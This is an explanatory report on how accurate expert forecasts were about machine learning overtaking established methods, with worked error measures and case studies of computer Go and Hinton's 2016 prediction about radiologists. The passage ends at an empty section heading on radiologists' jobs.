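# Expert predictions of when machine learning would displace established methods: which came too early, which too late, and why

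## What does it mean for a forecast to come too early or too late?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a system learns its behaviour from data, or from practice against itself, rather than from rules that programmers write. Experts have often tried to predict when such a system would overtake the established way of doing a task, whether that was a program built by engineers or the work of a profession. Some of their dates fell years after the event, as with the board game Go. Others passed with the older method still in use, as with a 2016 prediction about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. People who plan around such forecasts would want to know whether the errors lean in one direction. Finding out requires measuring the errors the same way in each case, and everyday language makes that hard.

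### Measuring the error

In this report, a forecast is too early if the forecaster expected machine learning to displace established methods sooner than it did, and too late if the forecaster expected it to take longer than it did. The terms need defining because "the prediction came too early" can also mean that the event happened before the predicted date, which is the opposite mistake. "Optimistic" and "pessimistic" are poor substitutes because a translator and an investor in translation software may disagree about which outcome is the hopeful one.

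A forecast's signed error is the year of the event minus the forecast year, so it is positive if the forecast was too early and negative if it was too late. This follows the usual practice in statistics. EPFL, the Swiss technical university, defines forecast error as outcome minus forecast in its entry on the term.

Suppose that in 2010 a port's chief engineer predicts that by 2020 a learned system will schedule the cranes better than the program her department wrote by hand. If a learned system first does so in 2025, the signed error is 2025 − 2020 = +5 years. If one first does so in 2016, the error is −4 years.

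A five-year miss is more serious for a short forecast than for a long one. The proportional error accounts for this by dividing the signed error by the forecast's original horizon. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) defines that horizon as the number of years from when the forecast is made to the date it names. The engineer's horizon was ten years, so her proportional error is +0.5 in the first case and −0.4 in the second. With a 25-year horizon, the same five-year miss would have given +0.2.

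*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that, of nine attributes, only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. By Kott and Perconti's account, the study also judged forecasts on this scale, counting one as successful if the event fell within 30% of the horizon on either side of the forecast year. A ten-year forecast could therefore miss by three years and a twenty-year forecast by six. Even with this allowance, 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones.

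Dividing a forecast's error by its horizon is still only a rough correction. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how errors should grow when a technology's cost follows a steady trend with random shocks. The shocks accumulate over time, and any mistake in estimating the trend adds a term to the squared error that grows with the square of the horizon. They studied cost rather than the date when one method overtakes another, so their result supports scaling errors by the horizon but doesn't establish the exact formula to use for such dates.

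The proportional error also has a lower limit but no upper one. It can't fall below −1, because an event can't come before the forecast is made (unless it has already happened and the forecaster has not noticed), but it can grow without limit because an event can be delayed indefinitely. A few events that take very long to arrive will therefore tilt a plain average over many forecasts towards "too early", so it is safer to count how many forecasts fall on each side or to use the median error.

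### Capability, deployment and displacement

Judging whether a forecast came too early or too late requires a date for the event, and often there are several. A learned system reaches capability when it matches or beats the established method on a defined test. Deployment comes when people regularly use the system outside tests. Displacement comes when the system leads them to use the established method less or employ fewer people in it.

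Suppose a sawmill owner predicts in 2010 that computers will do the work of the mill's timber graders by 2020. Graders inspect boards for knots and cracks and sort them by strength. In 2019, a machine-learning system grades a fixed set of 5,000 boards as accurately as experienced graders. In 2023, sawmills begin to use it in ordinary production. In late 2026, they still employ as many graders as ever, because they cut more timber and their insurers want a person to sign for each batch.

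| Reading of the sentence | Year of the event | Signed error | Proportional error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 2019 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Deployment | 2023 | +3 | +0.3 |
| Displacement | not by late 2026 | at least +6 | at least +0.6 |

The test showed that the owner was right about capability a year before his deadline, but the payroll showed that he was wrong about displacement. His admirers and critics can therefore both cite accurate facts.

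*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the apparent disagreement about AI timelines to differing definitions and targets. It separates technical capability from operational deployment and from the transformation of society, which is broader than the displacement of one method or occupation. The gap between capability and deployment can be long, and it varies by sector. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), AI coding assistants came into wide use among programmers within one to four years of their release, while medical systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training.

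Some researchers try to specify in their questions whether they mean capability or adoption. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, told respondents to call a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, whether or not it would choose to. For questions about whole occupations, they told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption". Such capability forecasts are hard to check because nobody can observe what a laboratory could have done. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, notes that a task somebody has achieved must have been feasible, but a feasible task may remain undone. A grader who waits for a public achievement will therefore tend to date the event later than the question intended, which pushes the signed error upwards,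 towards "too early".

### Programs and professions

The port's crane program and the sawmill's graders are both established methods, but they differ in what it takes to replace them. An engineered program usually has a narrow job and a measurable output, so its owner can run the learned system beside it on the same inputs, compare the scores and switch over. The learned system may therefore displace the program soon after it becomes good enough to do so, although it has more to beat for as long as engineers keep improving the program.

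A profession consists of many tasks, some of which nobody has written down, and licensing, liability and customers' wishes also shape it. A system may take over one task without changing the number of jobs, or may even increase it if cheaper work raises demand. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) criticises estimates of automation for relying on technological feasibility and leaving out economic feasibility, regulatory constraints and social acceptance.

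Experts give very different dates depending on whether they are asked about tasks or jobs. Grace and colleagues asked one group of researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another group when machines would be able to do so for every occupation. The aggregate forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. As worded, the two events are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap, but they suggest that some respondents may have taken the question about occupations to include adoption, despite its wording.

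The famous cases include both kinds of established method. A program that defeats the best Go players has outperformed people at a task, but that does not by itself put anyone out of work. The prediction about radiologists concerned a profession, so a good score on a set of scans could not show whether it was correct.

### What a date commits the forecaster to

Most of the dates that can be graded in bulk are median forecasts. A median forecast can be the middle answer in a group or the year by which a single forecaster gives the event a 50% chance. Grace and colleagues calculated a third kind. They asked each respondent for three pairs of year and probability, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each respondent's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%.

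The median answer has a practical advantage over the mean because a few extreme answers barely move it. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked several groups when machines would reach a high general level of intelligence, and let them pick any year up to 5000 or answer "never". In one group the median year for a 50% chance was 2048 and the mean was 2092. Extreme answers can only be late ones, as Müller and Bostrom point out, so a handful of them moves the mean far into the future.

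A forecaster who names a 50% year thinks the event is as likely to come before that year as after it. Such a forecast is about as likely to be too early as too late, as Alexander notes in *Through a Glass Darkly*, so one miss proves very little. Over many such forecasts, though, about half of the events should come before the date and half after. This is a special case of calibration, which Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, explains as the match between forecasts and real-world outcomes: of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance, about 30% occur.

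If twenty median forecasts were independent and well calibrated, they would split 15 to 5 or more unevenly between too early and too late only about 4% of the time, so such a split would suggest a bias. But forecasts about machine learning are seldom independent. One advance in technique can bring a dozen milestones within reach in the same year, and those dozen forecasts are then much weaker evidence of bias than a dozen independent ones.

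Public predictions rarely come with a probability. An executive who says "by 2020" may mean that the odds are even or that he is nearly certain. If he is nearly certain, he should expect the event to come well before 2020, so an arrival in 2016 fits his prediction even though the signed error is −4. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that long-range forecasters often omitted their degree of confidence or expressed it only in vague words such as "possibly" and "likely". Treating every date given without a probability as a median is an assumption, and it makes some cautious forecasts look too late.

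Even when a forecast states a date, grading it only as true or false hides how far off it was. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey of machine-learning researchers, gives the example of an outcome that almost occurs by the stated date. Under true-or-false grading, that forecast scores the same as one that was far off. Forecasters can avoid this problem by giving a probability for every year over a wide range.

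### Deciding whether the event has happened

A resolution criterion is the stated test for whether a predicted event has occurred. One of Muehlhauser's examples, a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, has a usable criterion because it can be checked against a measurement. Two of his examples from 1964 lack one. The first was for "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate a reliable forecast is. The second was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and Muehlhauser wonders whether a machine that did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else would count.

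The choice of criterion can shift the date of an event by years. Kott and Perconti, who graded forecasts of military technology, counted a system as having arrived once its builders had qualified it through tests and demonstrations, or once it was on sale or in experimental use. They did not require armies to field it widely, because that depends on whether a war breaks out. Another forecasting exercise they describe dated a technology's arrival to when it reached 30% adoption in industrialised countries. A forecast that was correct by Kott and Perconti's criterion could be too early by this one.

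Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in a research agenda also titled *Forecasting AI Progress*, want well-defined targets that graders can evaluate objectively and unambiguously. They concede that such targets are very difficult to create in practice, and for hard cases they point to work on resolution councils, panels that rule on whether an event has occurred. Levermore's grading of 32 tasks from a 2016 survey illustrates the difficulty. He judged that AI had achieved ten, but his 90% confidence interval ran from seven to fifteen. A more precise test would have narrowed that range, though perhaps by measuring something people care about less.

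Some forecasts have no outcome yet. Lehmann distinguishes events with a fixed date, such as elections, from events that can happen at any time, such as technological milestones. If the forecast year has passed and the event has not happened, the forecast was too early, but we know only the minimum error. The sawmill owner's prediction about jobs is off by at least six years in 2026 and will be off by at least seven in 2027 if nothing changes. If the event never happens, the error has no final value. If the forecast year is still ahead and the event has not happened, there is no error to record. Leaving out every unresolved forecast would be a mistake, because it would discard the overdue ones, all of which were too early.

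### Who counts as an expert

Four kinds of people make these forecasts, and they know different things. Machine-learning researchers know the techniques and the recent pace of progress. Grace and colleagues, who surveyed 2,778 of them, caution that these researchers are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that influence the technology's course. They are therefore better placed to predict when machine learning will be able to do a task than when it will be put to use.

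Practitioners such as doctors, drivers and translators know the parts of their job that a test doesn't measure, but they also have a stake in the forecast. *AI and jobs* reviews some research that drew on participants familiar with specific job tasks. It also describes a judgement of what current or near-future machine learning could automate, which can't be too early or too late because it set no precise time horizon.

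Company executives see unpublished results and decide what their firms will build, but they also have investors and customers to persuade. Sarma and colleagues report that some leaders of frontier AI laboratories expect AI to be able to do most economically valuable work within one to four years. They also recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

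Trained forecasters may know little about the subject and rely on general skill at estimating probabilities. The best known are superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's term for people with unusually accurate records in scored forecasting tournaments. Most forecasts in his Good Judgment Project were for one to six months ahead, and Muehlhauser concludes that they provide little evidence about whether anyone can forecast ten or more years ahead.

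## How wrong were the forecasts for computer Go?

Go is a Chinese board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. Forecasts about Go are easier to grade than forecasts about a profession because a match has a date and a winner. In October 2015 AlphaGo, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, became the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. In March 2016 it beat one of the best players in the world. Some experts had expected these wins to come decades later, and a few had predicted them to within a year or two.

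### Why Go was harder than chess

A chess program builds a tree of possible continuations from its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on. It scores the positions at the ends of the branches with a formula that mostly adds up the value of the pieces, then picks the move that leads to the best score it can force. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second.

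Go has too many moves for the look-ahead search that Deep Blue used in chess. *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (The New York Times, 1997) gives a chess player about 35 legal moves per turn and a Go player about 200. Looking four moves ahead therefore means examining about 1.5 million positions in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. A Go computer as fast as Deep Blue would have needed a year and a half to look fourteen moves ahead, even after discarding most of the branches.

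Scoring the positions is also harder. Go stones are all alike, and a group is worth something only if the opponent can't eventually capture it. Whether the opponent can may depend on a single stone. Strong players judge this by eye and often can't explain how.

Around 2006, programmers found a method that didn't need a scoring formula, Monte Carlo tree search. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, who built Go programs at the University of Alberta, describe it in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* (2014). From a given position, the program plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends. It does this many thousands of times, rates each candidate move by how often the random games that follow it end in a win, and explores the promising moves more deeply. These programs reached the level of strong amateurs.

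AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks, which are programs that adjust their internal connections to fit examples. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two kinds, a policy network that proposes moves worth considering and a value network that estimates who is winning. DeepMind trained them on games between human experts and then on games the program played against itself. AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs.

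AlphaGo's first professional opponent was Fan Hui, three times European champion, whom it beat 5–0 on 5–9 October 2015, according to Google Research's *AlphaGo* (2016). The following March it beat Lee Sedol of South Korea 4–1. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, prefers 2017 as the date for top human-level play, because AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, that May. The errors below use 2015 for forecasts about beating a professional and 2016 for forecasts about beating the best players. Grace's date would change the second reference year to 2017.

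### The chess forecasts that came first

People who made predictions about Go had usually seen earlier predictions about chess. Deep Blue's engineers worked out its scoring formula with grandmasters' help, so chess was a win for an engineered program, not machine learning. Some of the chess forecasts were too early and others too late, but they still matter as a precedent.

In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would surpass people at chess in ten years. Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, recalls the forecast in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) and notes that the goal took four times as long to reach. Deep Blue won the deciding game of its match on 11 May 1997 (Washington Examiner, *Be Afraid*, 1997). Simon's forecast was therefore 30 years too early, a signed error of +30 years and a proportional error of +3.

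David Levy recalls in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play* (2016) that in 1968, when he was Scottish chess champion, he bet the AI researchers John McCarthy and Donald Michie that he would not lose a chess match to a computer within ten years. He staked £500, more than half his annual salary. He won, and then won a further five-year bet against the computer scientist Dan McCracken. If McCarthy and Michie thought they would probably win, their forecast was also too early. Levy says he later published an article predicting that a program would first win a match against a reigning world champion in 1997, which was correct.

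Around 1980, somebody at a world computer chess championship asked the participants when a computer would beat the human champion. Ken Thompson, who invented the Unix operating system and built chess computers, said 2011, which was 14 years too late (a signed error of −14). He recalled that everyone else gave a very early date.

### What people predicted for Go

Two months after Deep Blue's win, Piet Hut, an astrophysicist in Princeton and a keen Go player, told The New York Times that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go, "maybe even longer". He argued that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months of practice. That was a fair description of the programs of 1997, but it did not show how fast they would improve. Jonathan Schaeffer, one of the Alberta programmers, told IEEE Spectrum that around 2004 he had thought a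 computer would not beat the grand masters in his lifetime, but by 2014 he found it plausible that one would do so soon.

Levy, who had been accurate about chess, told people for years that a program would reach world-champion level at Go in about 2035. After the Fan Hui match, he explained his mistake in HuffPost: experts could not say why one position was better than another, so he did not see how programmers could extract the knowledge a strong program would need. AlphaGo's networks learned from strong players' moves, so its designers did not have to extract that knowledge.

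Hsu came much closer. He wrote in 2007 that engineers could build a world-champion-level Go machine within ten years by brute force, the method of Deep Blue. He calculated that combining two ways of discarding unpromising branches would reduce the effective number of choices at each turn to about the fourth root of the number of legal moves. With better chips, he expected a machine about a million times as fast as Deep Blue. His date was right, but DeepMind relied instead on learned judgement and Monte Carlo search. Hsu had expected Monte Carlo search to play no significant part in beating the best players, according to *The Mystery of Go* (2014), an article in Wired.

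The same article contains the best-known of the late forecasts. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, had just watched a match in which the computer started with extra stones as a handicap. Asked when a machine would win without a handicap, he replied "I think maybe ten years", and added that he did not like to make predictions. The article's writer thought even ten years might prove too optimistic.

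Miles Brundage reports two of the more accurate forecasts in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), an essay he wrote between the Fan Hui and Lee Sedol matches. The Japanese programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in playing strength as of 2011 and calculated that programs would overtake people in four years. In 2015 Brundage asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long it would take to reach superhuman Go, and Bowling said five years at most.

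| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast year | Event year | Signed error | Proportional error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hut | 1997 | 2097 or later | 2016 | −81 or beyond | −0.81 or beyond |
| Levy | from the mid-1990s | about 2035 | 2016 | about −19 | depends on the starting year |
| Hsu | 2007 | by 2017 | 2016 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Yamashita | 2011 | 2015 | 2016 | +1 | +0.25 |
| Coulom | 2014 | 2024 | 2015 | −9 | −0.9 |
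| Bowling | 2015 | by 2020 | 2016 | −4 | −0.8 |

Hut's error is by far the largest in years, but Coulom's is slightly larger as a share of the forecast period. Coulom knew the programs as well as anyone, but the event came less than two years into the ten he predicted. Bowling and Hsu each gave a latest date, so their negative errors should not count against them. Yamashita's forecast is the only one on the list that was too early, by one year.

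### The show of hands in 2012

In June 2012 the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society of computer scientists, held a conference for the hundredth anniversary of Alan Turing's birth. During one panel, someone asked Thompson when computers would master Go. He first told the story of the chess championship, about which all his colleagues had been too optimistic, and then gave a highly pessimistic opinion about Go.

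The moderator then polled the audience by calling out numbers of years, counting down in tens from at least 90, and asking for a show of hands. A reasonable number of people chose ten years. When he asked who thought it would take less than ten, only one man spoke up, and the audience laughed. The man mentioned progress in analysing facial expressions and said that Go was a human problem as well as a logical one. He was right about the timing, since AlphaGo beat Fan Hui three years and four months later, but the analysis of facial expressions played no part in the win.

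The poll is poor evidence because "ninety years" could mean "within ninety years" or "in about ninety years". On the first reading, someone who expected a win in twenty years should raise a hand at ninety and keep it up until the count passes twenty. On the second, they should raise it only at twenty. New hands went up at fifty, which makes sense only on the second reading, but others in the hall may have followed the first. Some people may even have correctly forecast a win within ten years, raising their hands at ten to mean "ten or fewer" and lowering them at "less than ten" because they took that to mean a much shorter time.

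Many people also never raised a hand, perhaps because they thought a century was too short or didn't want to guess in public. Those who did vote had just heard a celebrated colleague warn them against early dates, and the count began with the latest dates. Probably few of them followed Go programs closely. The show of hands showed only that the audience found "less than ten years" funny, and it gives no median forecast to compare with the outcome. Anyone who really meant fifty years was 46 years too late, and anyone who meant ten was six years too late.

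Thompson's story was about other people's errors, which may also have mattered. His own chess forecast was off by fourteen years in the opposite direction, perhaps because he over-corrected for earlier failures.

### What a simple trend gave

A member of that audience could have made a better forecast with a little arithmetic. Strong amateurs hold dan grades, which rise with strength, and one grade is worth about one handicap stone. In June 2012 the program Zen was rated 5 dan on KGS, an online Go server. Programs had been gaining about one stone a year, and the best player in the world was fewer than five stones stronger than a 5 dan. At that rate, a program would reach the top in at most five years, by 2017, which gives a signed error of −1.

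The calculation holds up fairly well under other assumptions. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, equates the highest professional grade with amateur 9 dan, which makes the gap four stones and the calculated date 2016. Games from spring 2012 also support the calculation. Althofer told a Go forum in *Provocative Question* (2012) that Zen had just beaten Takemiya Masaki, a professional of the highest grade, with handicaps of five stones and then four. On computer-go.info's scale, the four-stone win suggests a strength of about 5.5 dan.

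The rate of improvement is less certain. The same site puts the leading program at the end of 1997 ten grades below 5 dan. Ten grades in fourteen and a half years is about 0.7 stones a year, which moves the date to 2018, still only two years too late. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, also found that improvements tended to be incremental and to form a fairly smooth curve, which is when extending a line makes sense.

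Soon after 2012, Go programs almost stopped improving. In a 2013 column, *見通せない向こう側になにかがありそう*, the professional player O Meien wrote that the programs had gained nearly a stone a year since the introduction of Monte Carlo methods but had come no closer to the top in the past year. He couldn't tell whether the current approach would ever produce an even contest with professionals. Araki (荒木, 2017), in *囲碁に対する2つの情報工学的アプローチ*, a doctoral thesis on computer Go, found hardly any improvement between about 2012 and 2015.

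Match results show the same stall. In March 2015, three years after Zen beat Takemiya, a program beat the champion Cho Chikun with a four-stone handicap but lost clearly with three (*ディープラーニングを用いたコンピュータ囲碁*, 2016). In a poster for a public match that spring, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence still rated the programs at amateur 5 or 6 dan (JSAI, 2015). A forecaster who used only the previous three years would have found almost no progress and predicted a date far in the future.

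This makes Coulom's forecast of ten years look more reasonable than it does in the table. It also means that the 2012 calculation was right partly by luck, because the trend behind it broke down and a new method, with far more hardware, made up the shortfall in about a year. Neural networks were already helping other programs by then. According to Brundage, a Facebook program had gained two to three grades within a few months, and an experimental version of Zen that reportedly used neural networks briefly reached the 7 dan range in January 2016.

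### Did experts really expect another decade?

Silver and colleagues described the win over Fan Hui as a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away". Newspapers repeated the claim, and it became part of the standard account of AlphaGo. Brundage disputed it, saying that he knew of no rigorous attempt to ask experts about the future of computer Go and that the claim arguably rested on "cherry-picked and unscientific expert polls". Besides citing Bowling's answer and Yamashita's extrapolation, he noted that he and others had publicly called Coulom too pessimistic well before the announcement. He also cited Alex Champandard's report that game-AI experts at a gathering about a year earlier had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress.

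He is right that there was no consensus. Of the six forecasters in the table, three named a date or a limit no more than five years after the event, and the 2012 poll isn't evidence of a consensus either. A few quotations account for much of the impression that there was one. *Notch one more for computers* (2014) reproduces a magazine passage that repeats Hut's sentence without his name, as if it were the newspaper's own verdict. Hut was an astrophysicist who liked the game, but at least one reader of that passage must have taken his opinion for that of experts in general.

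Still, sources other than DeepMind's publicity also record late forecasts. The Japanese article on the Cho match states that people had thought a win over a professional in an even game would take about ten more years. Schaeffer's and Levy's admissions concern their own beliefs, and both men had spent decades on game-playing programs. The forum thread that Althofer started is useful because its members wrote in March 2012, before anyone could select them for being wrong. One predicted the first win over a professional in an even game in ten years, which was about seven years too late. Another guessed that a professional would need a handicap against a program in five years or more, but that a top player would probably never lose with such a handicap. Althofer mentioned that several programmers had recently expected Monte Carlo methods to stop improving soon.

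Brundage's counterexamples are also a selection. Bowling gave his answer in a private conversation, and Brundage chose which extrapolation to cite. The dated forecasts tend to put the win too late, some by six years or more, and none put it more than a year too early. This tendency could be exaggerated, since after 2016 nobody had much reason to look up an old prediction that a computer would win at Go by 2005.

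Brundage also argues that the forecasters may have been predicting what smaller projects than DeepMind's would achieve. Earlier Go programs came from much smaller teams, and he could find none that ran on more than about 36 ordinary processors. Facebook's largest version used eight, plus 64 graphics chips. DeepMind had a team of 15 to 20, and the largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips. In DeepMind's own tests, changing the hardware alone moved the program from amateur to professional strength. Coulom's estimate of ten years may have been sensible for the programmers he knew. Levy wrote that he had failed to allow for Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, deciding to work on Go.

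## What was predicted for radiologists in 2016, and what happened?

In autumn 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made a forecast about radiologists that proved too early, whereas most of the dated forecasts for Go had put the computer's win too late. Hinton worked at the University of Toronto and Google, and later won a Nobel Prize in physics for his research on neural networks. At a conference in Toronto, he compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't looked down yet. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, according to the transcription on MRI Questions, a teaching website. He thought it "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning would "do better than radiologists", since it would learn from far more cases. (Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers.) He then hedged, saying,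 "It might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

The conference took place on 27 October 2016, according to its organiser, Creative Destruction Lab, a start-up programme at the University of Toronto's business school. The university's *2016 marks important turning point for artificial intelligence* (2016), published the same day, confirms that Hinton was there. Neither account mentions radiology, but the podcast Data Skeptic and the economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, both place the remark at this conference. Gans remembers Hinton on stage with Richard Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, and the organiser's photograph of the panel shows all three. The five years therefore run to 27 October 2021 and the ten to 27 October 2026.

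### Two predictions and a piece of advice

Hinton predicted that deep learning would read medical images better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. He also implied that hospitals would then have little need for radiologists, comparing them to a coyote that has run off a cliff but not yet looked down, and saying there were "plenty of radiologists already". His advice to stop training them followed only if both predictions were right. Gans points out that Hinton had the expertise to make the prediction about diagnosis, but that the advice depended on many things outside his field.

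The advice made some sense if the ten-year date was right, because radiologists take so long to train. A trainee writing in The New Republic in 2024 lists four years of medical school, a year of general medicine, four years of radiology and one or two years of further specialisation. Someone who entered medical school in 2016 would finish training in 2026 or 2027.

Four weeks before Hinton's talk, two physicians published a more careful forecast, *Predicting the Future*, in the New England Journal of Medicine (Obermeyer and Emanuel, 2016). They wrote that machine learning would "displace much of the work of radiologists and anatomical pathologists", who examine tissue samples, and expected this to take "years, not decades". Radiologists' images were already digital, and many of the questions about them had a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a tumour was malignant. Obermeyer and Emanuel expected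 general diagnosis to change more slowly, over the next decade, partly because doctors often have no definitive answer to train an algorithm on.

Obermeyer and Emanuel made a prediction about radiologists' work rather than their jobs, and they gave no year. Taken literally, "years, not decades" can't be proved wrong until about 2036, two decades after they wrote it. They also warned that an algorithm may fit accidental patterns in its training data, and that developers must test it on patients from other places and periods.

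Other forecasters were less cautious. *Rest assured, you are safe from artificial intelligence*, an editorial in the trade journal Applied Radiology, collected several of their statements. Emanuel had elsewhere called machine learning the "most potent threat" to radiology as a specialty. Andrew Ng, who founded Google's deep-learning project, had told The Economist that a radiologist might be in more danger of being replaced than Ng's own executive assistant.

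### What radiologists replied

The best-known reply came from Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University. According to Stanford AIMI's *RSNA 2017*, he told the Radiological Society of North America in November 2017 that AI would not replace radiologists, "but radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't". He compared the software to an autopilot, which handles the tedious parts of a flight while a pilot stays in the cockpit.

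Langlotz (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?*, pointed out that researchers usually compared an algorithm with radiologists on one disease or a handful, whereas a catalogue of radiological diagnoses has nearly 20,000 terms for disorders and findings, including rare ones that radiologists also train to spot. Langlotz also described earlier software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms, the X-ray images used to look for breast cancer. American radiologists bought it in large numbers after Congress provided extra payment for its use, but later research found no appreciable effect on their accuracy. Obermeyer and Emanuel had cited a 2008 trial of such software as evidence that an algorithm could already replace a second reader.

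Langlotz's comparison with bank tellers has held up less well, because teller employment eventually fell. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of cash machines in the United States rose from 60,000 to 352,000, but the number of tellers rose too, from 485,000 to 527,000. Langlotz also cited a government projection of 638,000 tellers for 2018. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted fewer than 500,000 that year, and the number has fallen further since.

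Langlotz was defending his own profession, but he also disclosed stock options in companies that develop AI for medical imaging.

### Did software learn to read images better?

About a year after Hinton's talk, Ng and colleagues at Stanford announced CheXNet, a neural network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. They trained it on a public collection of 112,120 X-rays and compared it with four radiologists on 420 X-rays held back from training. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of pneumonia cases found with the share of pneumonia diagnoses that are correct. CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. Ng publicly wondered whether radiologists should worry about their jobs, and The Economist's *AI, radiology and the future of work* repeated the comment.

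The comparison covered only one disease, and the radiologists had no patient histories or earlier images. Both scores were low because the radiologists often disagreed with one another, and the researchers had no independent diagnosis to settle who was right.

Systems of this kind also tended to lose accuracy in new hospitals. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 X-rays from three hospital systems to train networks on some systems and test them on others. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals. A network could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was far more common in one system's images than in the others', so a network could raise its score by recognising the hospital instead of the disease.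 Obermeyer and Emanuel had warned of this problem two years earlier.

Stronger evidence came from the MASAI trial in Sweden, in which researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women attending breast screening to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, software first scored the images for cancer risk, then one radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores and two read those with the highest. The radiologists had the software's marks on the images to guide them.

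The Lancet Digital Health published the full results on cancer detection in 2025. Radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. They made 44% fewer readings (61,248 compared with 109,692), and the share of women called back because of a false alarm was nearly the same (1.5% with the software and 1.4% without).

Finding more cancers at screening isn't always a benefit, because some would never have harmed the patient. A better test is how many cancers are found between screenings, since these include the ones radiologists missed. A 2026 paper in The Lancet reported 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without. The difference could have been due to chance, but the result met the trial's criterion for showing that screening with the software was no worse.

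MASAI compared radiologists working with software to radiologists working alone. A person still read every mammogram, so the trial can't show whether the software would have done better by itself. The trial also covered only breast cancer screening, while a hospital radiologist has to notice whatever is wrong.

Assessments of current software depend on which doctors it is compared with. Knowable Magazine reported in 2026 that AI matches or exceeds human physicians. In Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*, Álvaro Palazón, a Spanish radiologist who works on AI, says that on emergency X-rays of the chest, bones and joints, the software is as good as an ordinary radiologist or emergency doctor but not as good as a radiologist who specialises in such images. The writer Deena Mousa, quoted by Gans, says that most models look for a single finding in one type of image, so covering even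 a modest part of a radiologist's day would take dozens of them. Developers are trying to build broader systems. In September 2026, the Chinese portal 新浪网's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* reported that the journal Science had published a general-purpose imaging model from Alibaba.

### How many radiologists use it?

Regulators have approved far more systems than radiologists use. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 1,400 devices that use AI, roughly three quarters of them for radiology, according to El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo*. Authorisation lets a company sell a device but doesn't mean that any hospital has bought it.

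In a 2020 survey by the American College of Radiology, about 30% of radiologists said they used AI. In a 2024 survey of members of the European Society of Radiology, 48% did, up from 20% in 2018. Radiologists interested in AI were probably more likely to answer, so the true shares may be lower.

Use also varies greatly between hospitals. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, runs more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology and cardiology, according to Stempniak's *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The trainee in The New Republic had one rudimentary package on his workstation in 2024. AI is therefore in use in radiology, mainly as an aid to the doctors Hinton expected it to overtake.

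### What happened to the jobs?

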